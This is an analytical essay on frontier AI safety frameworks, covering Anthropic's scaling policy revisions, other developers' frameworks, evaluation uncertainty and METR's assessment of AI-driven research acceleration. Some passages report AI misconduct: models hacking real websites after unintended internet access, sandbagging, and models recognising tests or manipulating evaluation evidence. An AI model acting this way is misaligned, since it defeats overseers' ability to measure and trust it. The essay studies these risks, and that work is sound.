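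Anthropic says that lists of controls for future models proved "overly rigid". Its experience with ASL-3 supports this. To meet that standard, it developed increasingly accurate *classifiers*, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. A list written in 2023 could have required filters in general, but could hardly have specified the designs that worked.

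Whether an argument counts as strong, however, depends on who judges it. Anthropic concedes that one developer's view of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, so the requirement falls short of the accountants' test of reliability. The company thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If the case relies heavily on comparisons with competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must also approve it.

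Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the Risk Report leaves out so much that readers cannot properly assess it. The trust can also request a review. The reviewers may publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release. Each year, a third party separately checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

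In 2023 Anthropic put off writing the safeguards, though it had a deadline for doing so, at least until March 2025. It is now putting off finding someone else to judge them, with no deadline, on the grounds that no well-established organisations do this kind of work.

Some conditional commitments remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The condition now depends on competitors as well as on Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know whether the condition is met.

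### What became of the promises

Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic put off at least five definitions.

| To be defined later | First promised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations for ASL-4, before training an ASL-3 model | September 2023 | Promise dropped in March 2025 |
| Capability thresholds that require ASL-4 | October 2024 | Defined in words in March 2025 |
| Safeguards for automated AI research | October 2024 | Partly specified in March 2025, replaced in February 2026 |
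| Thresholds and safeguards for cyberattacks | October 2024 | No longer in the policy from February 2026 |
| ASL-4 safeguards | March 2025 | Never fully defined, replaced in February 2026 |

The cyber row is the least satisfactory because Anthropic removed the subject without explaining why. Williams and Freund point this out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and suggest that the company may have come to think a cyberattack is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Yet in the same year the US government based its definition of a covered frontier model on cyber capabilities.

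Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, at first reacted negatively to version 3.0, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. In earlier versions, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy dangerous models unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Without that promise, they argue, the company is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, whereas a Risk Report acknowledging high risk and justifying the release anyway will attract much less attention. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

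Williams and Freund became more positive on closer study. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and no other leading developer explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. The pause commitment had also been weaker than it looked, because an escape clause let the company relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk it was adding. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the commitment openly and add other measures.

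This is a reasonable defence of candour, but Anthropic could have dropped the pause and still bound itself to more than it did. Williams and Freund themselves propose two options that don't depend on what competitors do: minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability.

One way to tell whether a new version refines a promise or retreats from it is to compare what each version requires of the company for the same danger. If a model dramatically sped up AI development, version 2.1 required Anthropic to protect it at least against theft by states. Version 3.4 makes that level of protection a recommendation to the industry, and requires Anthropic to carry out ambitious security research, keep detailed records of its AI development and publish its findings. Anthropic now promises less for the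 same danger, which is a retreat even if the old promise was impossible to keep and the company was right to admit it.

By the same comparison, the company did better in two other cases. Under version 2.0, an ambiguous test result led to stronger safeguards than a preset pass mark would have required. Version 3.4 also has a more precise threshold for new biological and chemical weapons than version 2.1 did. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred specialists worldwide. "Otherwise" here means if the best AI models available were those of 2023. Because that date is fixed, the threshold doesn't rise each time someone releases a better model.

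The published record on other changes is too thin to judge them. Anthropic could settle the argument about the autonomy threshold by publishing the results that persuaded it the threshold was too low. It could do the same for ASL-4 by publishing an estimate of what the safeguards would have cost. Defenders of version 3.0 argued in part, as Williams and Freund report, that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. If that was the problem, the company should now declare such crossings sooner and describe the risks more frankly, and people can check whether it does.

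### The Seoul commitments and other developers

Anthropic hoped that competitors would copy its policy, and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Governments then encouraged the practice. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leading developers voluntarily committed to publish safety frameworks containing thresholds for intolerable risk. The commitments let each company set its own thresholds instead of specifying common ones.

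*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published frameworks by October 2025. Six signatories, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, had not. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed. Seventeen Chinese companies had separately committed to writing frameworks, but the researchers could not find any published ones.

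Google DeepMind issued a third version of its framework in September 2025 that made several definitions vaguer. The second version had described AI that speeds up AI research "substantially", and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The third compares the speed only with "historical rates". It also replaced two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks with a single threshold that has none. The company had previously written that it would update its safety arguments through further testing, but now wrote that it might do so if it considered this necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

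OpenAI's second framework, from April 2025, dropped an earlier commitment to search continually for unknown kinds of catastrophic risk. For the risk that a model escapes human control, the framework describes how a safe model would behave but gives no measurable thresholds. OpenAI has stronger internal oversight than Anthropic. A standing advisory group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, and a board committee can reverse management's decision.

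Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments without giving clear reasons. For example, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places between February and August 2025. The researchers contrast this with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, for which the company published extensive reasoning. Readers can dispute that reasoning, but they can't tell whether Google DeepMind found the old numbers in its thresholds misleading or merely inconvenient.

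### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks in a study for SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management. They published the study in December 2025 and later revised it. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. On each criterion, a framework received one of seven marks, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the best possible practice. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results.

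One criterion was whether a company gives numerical thresholds for all its risks. The scoring was lenient, because a company could earn credit for naming a benchmark without yet giving the score that would trigger safeguards. Another criterion was whether the company has a policy of stopping development if its safeguards fall short. The table gives the revised marks.

| Company | Overall | Numerical thresholds | Policy on stopping |
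|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 25% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 10% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 10% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 0% | 25% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 25% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Even with the lenient marking, eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds, and none scored more than 25%. If a benchmark has no threshold, the developer can run it, publish the result and then decide what the result means. No company gave a probability and severity for the greatest risk it would accept.

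A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues infer that most developers could commit to much more than they do. This is true at least of written commitments, though companies with less capable models may find it easier to make promises they don't expect to have to keep.

The study assesses companies' written policies, not their practices. Its scores for Anthropic are based on the policy before version 3.0, which came out while the researchers were revising the study. The scores also depend on judgement. In the first version, Meta scored 75% for its policy on stopping and OpenAI 25%, but in the revision both scored 50%, although the study records no change in either company's framework. Differences of a few points between companies therefore mean little. The shared gaps are better supported, because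 no plausible rescoring would raise scores of 0% and 10% to a pass.

The criteria come from a risk management framework that several of the same researchers had helped write, drawing on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers have not shown that developers with higher scores cause less harm, which would be difficult with so few serious incidents to compare. A company could also raise its score by adding arbitrary numbers, though outsiders can at least check such a number, as they did with Mantel's.

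## Can evaluations show that a model has crossed a threshold?

A developer that publishes a numerical threshold still has to measure its models against it. Safety policies set thresholds for abilities such as helping someone build a weapon, which nobody can test directly without building one. Evaluators use substitutes, such as exam questions, software tasks or laboratory work with harmless organisms, and then have to infer the ability from the results. Anthropic's models have approached two such thresholds, one for biological weapons and one for automated AI research. Testing did not settle whether they had crossed either one. Anthropic applied safeguards against the biological risk as a precaution, and declared the research threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

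### From a score to an ability

Anthropic (2023) defined success at half of a list of tasks as an early sign that a model could copy itself and survive. Anyone with the tasks and the model could check whether it met this definition, but the definition alone did not establish that a model scoring 50% was close to surviving on its own.

Suppose survival takes ten steps, such as renting a server and copying files to it, and a model succeeds at each step half the time. It scores 50% and meets the definition. Its chance of completing all ten steps on the first try is 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 1,000. If it can try each step up to three times, its chance of passing a given step rises to 87.5%, and its chance of completing all ten rises to about 26%. Two models with the same score could therefore pose very different risks, depending on whether they notice their mistakes and can try again.

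A short test also leaves a lot to chance. If a model passes 8 tasks out of 20, it scores 40%, so on a literal reading of the definition it has not crossed the 50% threshold. But the 20 tasks are supposed to represent a much wider range of things the model might do. If they are a random sample of that range, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 19% to 64%, so the model could be far below the threshold or well above it. With the same 40% success rate, the test would need about 110 tasks before the interval excluded 50%. Evaluators also don't pick tasks at random. They pick tasks they can set up safely and grade, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

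Real intervals can be just as wide. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours in March 2026, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval would show that the model had passed a threshold of eight hours, but not whether it had passed one of 24 hours.

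More tasks would narrow the interval, but a model's failure still wouldn't prove that it lacks the ability. Someone may later get it to succeed with better prompting or tools. Anthropic's 2023 definition allowed for this by counting anything a model could do after extra training that cost less than 1% of the original training. Anthropic acknowledged in the same policy that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what such models can do.

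In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to find a quick upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's abilities by giving it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed, and METR concluded that it could not bound the model's abilities without writing harder tasks. It still judged, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. A test can give an upper bound only if the model fails enough of it, so evaluators have to keep writing harder tasks as models improve.

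### Biology

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for testing in stages. Evaluators might first give a model a simple multiple-choice test and run a thorough evaluation only if it did well. The quick test works as a screen as long as models fail it, because a model that gets basic facts wrong is unlikely to be much help to an attacker.

Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence of high risk either. A model might correctly answer every question about growing a virus and still be little help to a beginner whose cell cultures keep dying, since much laboratory skill is manual.

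The more direct approach is to observe people working with the model. The 2023 policy described an experiment in which evaluators recruit people about as skilled as real attackers, give half of them access to the model and compare how well the two groups do. Anthropic later supported what it calls an extensive wet-lab trial, which involves practical laboratory work, and says the results "remain ambiguous". Its announcement does not include the trial's design or any figures.

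A trial can easily be too small to show whether a model helps. Suppose 100 beginners attempt a harmless procedure that uses some of the same techniques as weapons work. Five of the 50 with only a search engine succeed, as do 10 of the 50 who also have the model. The model seems to have doubled the success rate. But the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.7 to 5.4, so the model might have lowered the success rate or raised it more than fivefold. A larger trial would narrow the range, but each extra participant needs weeks of laboratory space and supervision.

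Anthropic also attributes the ambiguity to more powerful models being available by the time such studies finish. This delay matters more for reassuring results than for alarming ones. If a trial shows that last year's model helped beginners a great deal, this year's model is probably at least as helpful, but if last year's model made no difference, the trial shows little about this year's.

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without first determining whether the model had crossed the threshold that requires them. Its 2024 policy called for the same action whether Anthropic was unsure or knew that a model had crossed the threshold. This seems the right rule for a danger of this size, and Anthropic says it could implement the safeguards at reasonable cost.

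A precautionary rule has limits. It gave Anthropic a reason to act, but the company found that it offered little to persuade governments and competitors. The rule also depends on the safeguards being not too burdensome. A company that is unsure whether its model has crossed a threshold may accept filters, but is much less likely to accept a long pause.

### A threshold for the speed of research

The automated research threshold covers AI systems that do, or greatly speed up, the work of large teams of leading researchers. If AI speeds up AI research, the other dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone is prepared for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats the threshold as met if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress for reasons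 that probably relate to automation.

For progress to count as dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI abilities to improve at double the rate it would have expected without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. And the trend must look likely to lead to still faster progress if it continues.

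Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before and improves its methods enough to make each unit of computing three times as effective, for a ninefold gain (3 × 3). At double the rate, the gain in one year would be about 81-fold (9 × 9).

Anthropic reworded this threshold twice in the five months after it published version 3.0. It described the changes in version 3.1, from April 2026, as mostly clarifications, though some were substantive. Version 3.4, from July, covers a case in which progress would have slowed to half its usual rate because the easy improvements had run out, but AI assistance kept it steady. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress relative to what it would have been without AI. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold,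 because a steady trend gives no particular reason to expect acceleration. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The change made the criterion easier to measure, because anyone with the data can observe a trend, but the rate of progress without AI assistance is guesswork. It also meant that fewer situations would meet the criterion, at a time when the company's models were getting close to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he nevertheless expects Anthropic to modify or otherwise get around a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would like companies to honour a threshold even then, because the point of an if-then commitment is to agree on the response in advance.

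### Just under two

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was the first full test of the July wording. It covered the company's models as of 15 July, a week after the wording took effect. Anthropic concluded that it had not met the threshold, but SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two "seems plausible".

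METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because no measurement of research progress is accurate enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and the public wording made a result that was too close to call look like a pass. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed what METR calls an early warning threshold. Both can be true, because such a threshold is meant to give warning before the risks become high.

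Two of Anthropic's own measures also differed on how far ahead one model was. One tests how well models can substitute for the company's researchers. The other, the AECI, is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Mowshowitz reports that an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8% on the substitution test, well above Mythos 5 at 50.3% and Mythos Preview at 54.8%. On the AECI, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month's progress. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built it for internal research and didn't train it in the general skills that the index rewards. Mythos 5 also scored lower than Mythos Preview on the substitution test, although METR had found it generally better than an early version of Mythos Preview at hard software tasks. The choice of test therefore partly determines which model appears closest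 to automating research.

### METR's assessment

From August to October 2026, METR carried out a larger study inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the study with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, the team was not unanimous.

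| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |
| AECI scores since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The threshold of 2 falls inside the interval for the main analysis. Brinsa points out that this interval reflects only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions about task difficulty. METR found that most alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

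METR's baseline also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy, which requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate of progress. METR instead compared recent progress with the average since March 2024. Suppose a company's scores rose by an average of 10 points a year in the earlier period, with a best stretch of 13 points a year, and now rise by 19. Progress is now 1.9 times as fast as the average but only about 1.5 times as fast as the best stretch. Brinsa mentions a related doubt, that Anthropic may have had a slow period before late 2025 that makes the later increase look larger than it is.

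The threshold also requires automation to be a plausible cause of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher number in informal polls on the company's internal chat, saying on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa objects that feeling more productive is different from building better models faster. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, argues that the two figures may be consistent. If computing power still grows threefold, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a total gain of 81 requires methods to improve by a factor of 27, which is three normal years' worth of improvement. Researchers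 also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate at which methods improve grows only with the square root of the labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a range of assumptions to estimate four to nine times, or perhaps ten after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The match with the poll is interesting but weak evidence, because Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain and METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

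METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can't check the most important parts of METR's case. The redactions cover estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, as well as details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, and it is more than commercial for a company worried about the speed of AI development. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

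Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could instead see a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in pace. Scores for unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, but METR did not have access to those models and relied on scores Anthropic supplied. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

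### Met on expectation

In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and Cotra concluded the next day that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

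The policy allows this, because Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubling. The word "expect" is useful in a warning threshold because proving a doubling would take a year or more of data, and by then the faster progress would have happened. The declaration is some evidence against the prediction that Anthropic would modify a threshold rather than admit to crossing it, although a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose such things.

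But the declaration leaves the question of measurement open. Cotra believes the doubling has already happened, while Anthropic says only that it is coming. Outsiders can't test an expectation as they could test a model, particularly when the forecasts behind it are confidential.

It also isn't clear whether the declaration triggers the compulsory outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, which applies once a model has crossed the research threshold. If the declaration is based on models Anthropic has yet to build, the company could argue that no existing model has crossed the threshold. The more natural reading is that the next report needs a review, since Anthropic presumably wanted outside scrutiny to begin with the declaration. Anthropic could remove the doubt by confirming that reading.

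### The experimenter's regress

When people disagree about whether a test works, they often need to know the right answer to judge the test. If the test is the only way to find that answer, they can't check the test without already trusting it. The sociologist Harry Collins named this problem the *experimenter's regress* after studying physicists who disagreed over an early claim to have detected gravitational waves. To know whether the detector worked, the physicists had to know whether there were waves strong enough to detect, which they could learn only from a working detector.

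Anthropic's first policy had the same difficulty. If a model reached a warning threshold, the company had to pause training and analyse the risk. If it then found that the test had been "overly conservative" and that the model was not close to dangerous, it could write new tests and resume training. This was sensible, because some tests are too easy, but Anthropic needed other evidence that the model was safe before it could find that the test was wrong. If that evidence came from similar tests, or from a general sense that the model wasn't dangerous, the company would in effect have judged the test by whether it gave the expected answer.

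Evidence that doesn't depend on the disputed test would avoid the circularity. A laboratory trial can provide it, because what anyone believes about the model doesn't affect whether a cell culture survives. For automated research, a company could randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI and time them, which would be better than asking staff how much faster they feel. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of a staff survey. METR criticised the survey for its sample size, its questions and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A randomised trial would still measure only the speed of individual tasks, and someone would have to work out, as Cotra did, what that implies for overall progress.

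Incidents are another source of outside evidence. In the August report, Anthropic argued that its monitoring would probably catch seriously misbehaving models. Mowshowitz replies with an incident at Anthropic. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three cases they hacked real websites. Nobody noticed until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records. Without this incident, a company might have concluded that its monitoring was good because it had found so few problems. The incident shows that it had found so few at least partly because it missed some. The absence of incidents is much less useful as evidence of safety, because one would expect a rare disaster not to happen for a long time even if the risk were far too high.

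Independent replication could also break the regress if outsiders gather their own evidence. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few of its own tests, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. This kind of assessment adds an independent judgement, and METR's reviews show that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic. But if Anthropic's benchmark scores were misleading, METR would largely have been misled too.

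Outsiders also face growing technical difficulties. After testing public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Checking forecasts would take less work. Since Anthropic declared the research threshold met based on its expectations, it could write down what it expects of its next few models and give the document to METR. METR could publish the forecasts once the models were out and the figures were no longer sensitive. If the models fell well short, that would show the company's expectations were too high, and if they matched the forecasts, its next forecast would deserve more trust.

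### When the model recognises the test

These methods assume that the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. But a model that recognises an evaluation might behave better than it normally would, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a future model might be aware enough to conceal its abilities under some forms of testing. Version 3.4 of its policy gives this as a reason the company can't guarantee that it will always be able to show its systems are safe.

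A high score on a test of ability is good evidence even if the model recognises the test, because a model can't fake solving a problem. Low scores become less reliable, because the model could be failing on purpose. Tests of behaviour also become less reliable, because a dangerous model has a reason to act like a safe one. Mowshowitz argues that recognition undermines tests of behaviour far more if the model really is dangerous.

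Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and safe models pass a behaviour test 95% of the time. If dangerous models pass only 20% of the time, about 2% of the models that pass are dangerous, so the test is very informative. If dangerous models recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, about 9.5% of the models that pass are dangerous, barely below the 10% among untested models. Evaluators might see almost the same overall pass rate as they would if every model were safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

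Developers also use AI to write tests, grade answers and search records for suspicious behaviour, so a model may have helped evaluate itself or its successor. Anthropic has declared that it has now reached the automated research threshold. It recommends that companies at this threshold meet very high standards of evidence and carefully analyse whether AI systems could have manipulated that evidence.

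In the August report, Claude reviews the risk assessment of its own model family. According to Mowshowitz, the review raised a real concern that a developer who knows what its tests will measure may end up training towards them. Criticisms in such a review are useful because people can check them, but its approval is much weaker evidence, since a model that was concealing a problem would also approve.

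## What follows when acceptable means no worse than what was accepted before?

When tests can't show how dangerous a system is, they may still show whether it is more dangerous than another system. US regulators of medical devices and European railway engineers have relied on such comparisons for decades. AI developers now use them in their safety policies, and an EU code for the most capable models includes them too. But if each newly accepted system becomes the baseline for the next, small increases in risk can add up to a large increase that nobody approved.

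### Substantially equivalent

In 1976 Congress began requiring makers of the riskiest new medical devices to show the FDA that their products were safe and effective. Thousands of older devices were already on sale, and most remained so. If every new device had needed full approval, the makers of the old ones would have faced little competition. The law therefore offers a shorter route, called 510(k) after its section number. A company can sell a new device if the FDA agrees that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, which the agency calls the *predicate*.

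The new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If the technology differs, the company has to show that the difference raises no new kinds of safety questions and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests are often enough. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and the chain can run back to a product from before 1976. Those first products qualified because they were already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court agreed with a lower court that the process focuses on equivalence, not safety.

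In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one such chain from the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, back through 95 devices and more than five decades. Its maker, DePuy, recalled the implant in 2010 after British registry data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. A voluntary recall does not stop other companies from using a device as a predicate. A device loses that status only if the FDA takes it off the market or a court finds it in violation of the law.

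The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, a body of independent experts, to review the process. The institute's 2011 report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, concluded that 510(k) clearance does not establish that a device is safe and effective, because nobody had systematically assessed most of the devices at the start of the chains. It recommended replacing the process. The committee said it was not calling the cleared devices unsafe, since it lacked the data to judge them either way.

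The FDA replied that it should keep the route, and has since tried to improve the baselines. In 2018 it reported that nearly a fifth of recent clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old, and it encouraged companies to choose newer ones. In 2019 it let makers of some well-understood devices meet fixed, published performance criteria instead of matching a predicate. Draft guidance from 2023 advises companies to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls, but a company that ignores this advice can still get clearance.

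The FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices had passed 1,000 entries by 2025, and more than 95% had 510(k) clearance, according to published counts. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger examined the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 for *The Lancet Digital Health* (2023). More than a third descended from devices that contained no AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device to the next, so a program that looks for one condition might have been cleared by comparison with a program that did something else. They found only a few recalls that may have involved the AI itself. That is mildly reassuring, but an AI error that leads to a missed diagnosis is much harder to notice than a failed hip implant.

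### Globally at least as good

European railway engineers call their version of the rule GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". It requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. "Globally" allows trade-offs, so a driverless metro can be acceptable even if its doors injure a few more passengers, provided it prevents enough collisions to make up for those injuries.

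EU Regulation 402/2013, on railway safety, also lets engineers justify a change by comparison with a reference system. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. Its functions, operating conditions and environment must be similar to those of the new system. A hip design from before 1976 might well not qualify for approval today, but 510(k) doesn't require it to.

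Under these conditions, a comparison can be better evidence than a direct estimate. A railway that has carried passengers for 20 years has a measured accident rate, which includes the effects of tired staff, bad weather and everything else that a theoretical model might leave out. If engineers change only the signalling, they can use that rate as the baseline and concentrate on what the new signals do differently.

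An organisation has to compare an existing process with AI before replacing it, and *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for doing so even without the correct answers needed to score the two. Those answers are often missing because outcomes arrive late, checking is expensive or nobody kept full records, especially for long-standing systems that people consider safe "by convention". A hospital might never learn how many urgent patients its nurses sent home by mistake, yet still be able to find out whether new software would send home more. That would be a good reason to prefer one over the other, but it wouldn't show that either was good enough. If the hospital later replaced the software, it would be comparing the next product with one whose error rate it had never known.

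### How a moving baseline drifts

Suppose a regulator lets each new system be up to 10% riskier than the last one it accepted, because such a small difference hardly seems worth disputing. If the original system has a risk of 1, its first successor may have a risk of 1.1, the second 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, and the *n*th 1.1<sup>*n*</sup>. The eighth may have a risk of 1.1<sup>8</sup>, or about 2.14, more than double the original. The twenty-fifth could pass with almost 11 times the original risk.

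Few rules openly allow a 10% increase in risk, but relying on a test that can't detect one has the same effect. If 5% of patients with an old implant need another operation, a 10% increase would raise that to 5.5%. A trial would need about 31,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Such undetected differences would partly cancel out if new devices were as likely to be safer as riskier. They accumulate when companies benefit from changes that add risk, such as using a cheaper material, or when companies can choose the weakest predicate available.

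A fixed baseline stops the drift. If the regulator compares every system with the original and allows up to 10% more risk, the limit is 1.1 times the original risk for both the eighth system and the twenty-fifth.

A fixed baseline, however, ignores progress. If devices are getting safer, a regulator that still compares them with the products of 1976 asks too little, which is why the FDA has promoted newer predicates. A baseline that could only move towards safety would reflect progress without letting the accepted risk rise. The regulator would compare each system with the safest comparable one so far, or at least never with one riskier than the original.

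Alaga and Chen (2025) apply the distinction to AI in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A *pre-AI* baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI* baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applied. They warn that with a post-AI baseline, each model can look only slightly riskier than the last while their combined risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers name their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes too high.

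A pre-AI baseline gets harder to use over time. In a trial of whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, the comparison group is supposed to work without AI, but many search engines now use it to answer questions. Evaluators can block those answers, but they can't easily recruit people who have learned nothing from AI in the past three years.

### From a footnote to a procedure

Anthropic's first safety policy used something close to a pre-AI baseline. Anthropic measured the added danger of misuse against search engines and textbooks, and excluded other advanced AI systems from the comparison. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it might relax its safeguards if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became more widely available from other sources, but that other companies' models would not count. The fact that another company's model posed a catastrophic risk "does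 not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The stated purpose was to avoid a race to the bottom.

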